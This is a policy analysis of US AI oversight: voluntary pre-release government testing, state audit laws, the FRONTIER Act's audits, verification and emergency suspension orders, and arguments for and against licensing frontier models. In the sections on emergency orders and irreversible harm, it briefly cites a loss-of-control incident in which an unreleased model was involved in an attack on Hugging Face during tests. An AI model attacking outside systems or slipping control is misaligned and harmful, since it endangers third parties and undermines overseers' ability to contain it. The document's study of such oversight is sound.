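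## Audits, government testing and the licensing debate in the West

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues made an early case for government control over the most capable models. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that models spread easily. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, backed by a regulator with enforcement powers. In the strictest version, a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

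California, New York and the EU have since adopted much of the reporting but not the licence. American governments have introduced or proposed three measures that are stricter than reporting but less strict than a licence: outside audits, government tests before release and orders to suspend a model.

### Government access before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its opening rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the order makes early government access voluntary.

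Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes a procedure in which federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it can choose together with officials. The order also directs agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities use covered models to repair security weaknesses before attackers find them.

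A developer can decline to take part without penalty, according to The Next Web. A bad result has no automatic legal consequence. If the NSA found that a model could break into the controls of a power grid, officials could warn the utilities and ask the developer to wait, but the order would not let them stop the launch. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The benchmark also covers only cyberattacks, so it would not detect that a model could help people make a virus, as in the earlier example.

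The length of the access period was contentious. Tom's Hardware reports that a draft Trump abandoned in May allowed 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much developers have used the arrangement, because the benchmark is classified and nondisclosure terms cover the access. Morrison Foerster mentions credibility with national security agencies and influence over the choice of partners as reasons for companies to take part. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and suggests that the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

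### The White House accord and audits in the states

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company that receives a bad audit can keep its model on the market. But if a company publicly promised an audit and then avoided it, a state attorney general might argue that it had misled the public. California's attorney general makes that argument about OpenAI's safety promises.

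An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. The legislatures of California and New York removed such audits from their own bills. An annual audit can reveal that a company has neglected its safety work, but it is poorly timed to stop a particular release. If the auditor visits each January, a model launched in February may be on the market for 11 months before anyone outside the company examines it.

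Two bills introduced in California in 2025 addressed who should check AI models. Under one of them, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the state would approve private organisations to certify models, and developers could choose whether to apply. In an early version, certification would give a developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A model that failed could still go on sale, but without that defence. The defence would give companies a reason to seek an outside test, but it would also make it harder for an injured person to sue if the certifier had been too lenient.

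AB 1405, by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with limits on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct. It would not have required any company to commission an audit.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with two colleagues from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 computing operations and the transparency report from California's law, and adds three kinds of outside control (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

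| Control | Companies covered | Who examines the company, and when | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | An outside auditor, once a year | A published report, and a possible fine for breaking the framework |
| Independent verification | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | A licensed organisation, continuously, with a report at least every six months | Recommended corrections, or referral to the Secretary of Commerce |
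| Emergency order | Every frontier developer | The Secretary of Commerce, at any time | Suspension or restriction of the model |

The compliance auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. In the virus example, the company would probably pass, because its framework left the decision to the chief executive. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could make passing harder by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, a power no official has in California.

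The verifier has the broader task of judging whether the company has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The company in the example would need a verifier if it had kept up its annual revenue of $2 billion for three years and spent $10 billion on AI. The verifier could conclude that safeguards failing in 20 of 100 attempts were inadequate, even though the company had followed its framework exactly.

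The verifier would send its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain its planned response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was enough. The bill doesn't itself require the company to carry out the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

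Companies would hire their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to please their clients. As a check on this, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, and would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that had approved inadequate safeguards. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may persuade more organisations to do the work but removes one reason to do it carefully.

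Verification might not begin until the second half of 2028, even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend all or part of a model's development, internal use or deployment if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not include this power.

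An order would at first be provisional and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold the hearing and decide. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

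At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The main difference from a licence is that a developer could still launch a model without permission, and the government would need a reason to intervene.

The word "imminent" may be less strict than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A Secretary could argue that the risk need only exist now, even if the harm might be years away. A company would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and courts would probably have to decide.

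An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its output. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

The government would also receive more reports that might justify an order. Loss of control would have to be reported within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

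### State laws and the November revision

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the existing laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The bill would also stop states from requiring certification or approval before release as a way to limit catastrophic risk, and it would not create a federal licence.

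General laws would remain in force, including those California is using against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal duties.

The bill could leave a regulatory gap because its federal framework and audit duties start a year after it becomes law, while its ban on state rules has no delayed start. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

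The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, but the ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The ban in the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. The June draft also included whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

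Supporters of a single national law want to spare companies from following many different ones. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the June draft, said a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the country fall behind China. Liz Shuler, president of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, objected to restricting states' efforts to protect working people. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes both.

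The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to only a handful of developers.

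On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The bill would set a minimum standard and let states keep stricter rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

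If the revised bill keeps the July deadlines, the federal 72-hour limit for incident reports would replace California's 15-day limit, while SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would remain in force. Other provisions, such as fines, would be harder to compare. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation, while the July bill allows up to $1 million per day, so the federal maximum would be higher only if the violation lasted more than three days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is "more protective".

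### Proposals to halt a deployment after the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and several proposals for the new Congress go further than the July bill. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Its plan is a set of recommendations that a member of Congress would have to turn into a bill.

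Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several related plans:

- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public.
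- Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties.

Lieu's bill would let officials act only after an incident. Khanna's comes closest to licensing, because the word "unauthorised" implies that someone can give authorisation. Its effect, however, depends on safeguards that nobody has written yet.

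None of these proposals was law at the start of December. The FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month, Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could be eligible for a floor vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January must start again.

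Even then, the president, whose own order excludes a licence, could veto the bill. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A narrower emergency power has better prospects, because Republicans already support the FRONTIER Act.

### Irreversible harm and late penalties

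Supporters of licensing argue that some harms, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, are too severe to deal with afterwards through fines. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that governments already require licences in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Sanders and Casar apply similar reasoning in their bill.

The FRONTIER Act offers an alternative in which most models would launch without delay and the Secretary of Commerce would intervene in the rare dangerous case. This could work for a model on a company's own servers if officials recognised the danger before a criminal exploited it. It would do little about published weights, because nobody can recall them. Requiring permission before release is therefore easiest to justify for open-weight models with dangerous abilities.

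But a licence to release models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during tests and involved an unreleased model. To prevent such an attack, the government would have to license training or testing as well. Officials would then have to supervise everyday research and judge a model before anyone knew what it could do.

### Developers as judges of their own risks

Anderljung and colleagues also doubted that companies would regulate themselves adequately, since competition rewards those that release models quickly. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Three years later, the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over the wording of the company's own framework illustrated the problem with self-regulation.

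The usual reply is that the outside judge can be a private organisation rather than the government. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on such organisations, which can specialise and may hire experts more easily than a ministry. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits.

Outside verification deals with only part of the problem, because under the July bill a company could often release a model despite its verifier's objections. Supporters of a licence want an outside body to decide whether a model can be released.

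### Whether officials can test for safety

A regulator needs to know what a safe model is before it can sensibly refuse a licence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that safety depends on how people use a model. A request for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the user is a marketer or a criminal, because the harm may come from a link the user adds later, and a test of the model alone would miss that.

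Their argument is convincing for fraud, where the harmful request looks like an ordinary one, but less so for a model that can break into a well-defended network by itself. Testers can measure that ability with exercises like those CAISI gave DeepSeek's model, and the NSA benchmark also depends on the ability being measurable. But measuring it doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept. A licensing agency would still have to set that limit, which the EU Code leaves to each company.

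In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues questioned whether licensing and other proposed rules were technically and institutionally feasible. A badly staffed agency could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence.

Governments can build expertise if they pay for it. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk. Reviewing only the few most capable models would also keep the agency small. The objection that governments lack expertise is a good reason to build the agency before giving it a veto, but it also applies to private verifiers, who need the same experts.

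### Delay and the advantage of large companies

A review also delays useful models, including those that help hospitals and utilities defend their networks. If a company replaced its leading model every six months, a 90-day wait would take up about half of that model's time as the company's newest product. A 30-day wait would take up a sixth, and a 14-day wait about 8 percent. The delay would be shorter if officials tested the model while the company ran its own tests.

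A legal deadline could limit the delay, but the law would have to specify what happens if officials miss it. If the model is then approved automatically, a dangerous one could get through because the agency was busy, but if the company has to keep waiting, the deadline does little to limit the delay. China's generative AI filing has no national time limit.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that large companies want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm invests in start-ups, so he has a financial interest, but Narayanan and Kapoor also warned in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry. China's filing requirement similarly favours large companies.

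A high threshold would reduce this problem. A start-up that trains a small model would not need a licence, and a company that spends $10 billion on AI can afford a review. The rule would still hurt a new competitor when it first reached the threshold, because an established company could keep selling its approved models while the newcomer waited for its first approval. An open-source developer would also have to show that its model was safe even after users had removed the safeguards.

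### A veto over models and a veto over speech

Officials who can refuse a model for safety reasons may be tempted to refuse one because they dislike its answers. Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech group FIRE, told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that AI regulation could let a few people decide which ideas and questions were acceptable for everyone else. Andreessen also warned of censorship and contrasted American AI with China's, which he described as a tool for controlling the population.

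China's filing process emphasizes political content, which gives these critics a real example. But China designed its rules to control information from the beginning. They show how a government that wants censorship can use an approval system, and they are weaker evidence that reviewing models for cyberattack and weapons risks would lead to censorship.

Supporters of a licence can therefore reply that the law should limit officials to a short list of dangerous abilities, such as those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but a list helps only if officials respect it. American governments also take an interest in what models say about politics. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. An official who disliked a model's answers could block its release and give hacking as the reason.

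In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed states to review films before release only under strict conditions. The censor had to prove that the right to free speech did not protect a film, act within a short fixed period, and let a court decide promptly. Lawyers disagree about how far the same right protects AI models, but a licensing law could adopt these conditions anyway.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet some of them. The Secretary must justify the order at a hearing and faces fixed deadlines. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. A company could therefore have to keep its model off the market for 45 days before a judge examined the Secretary's reasons.
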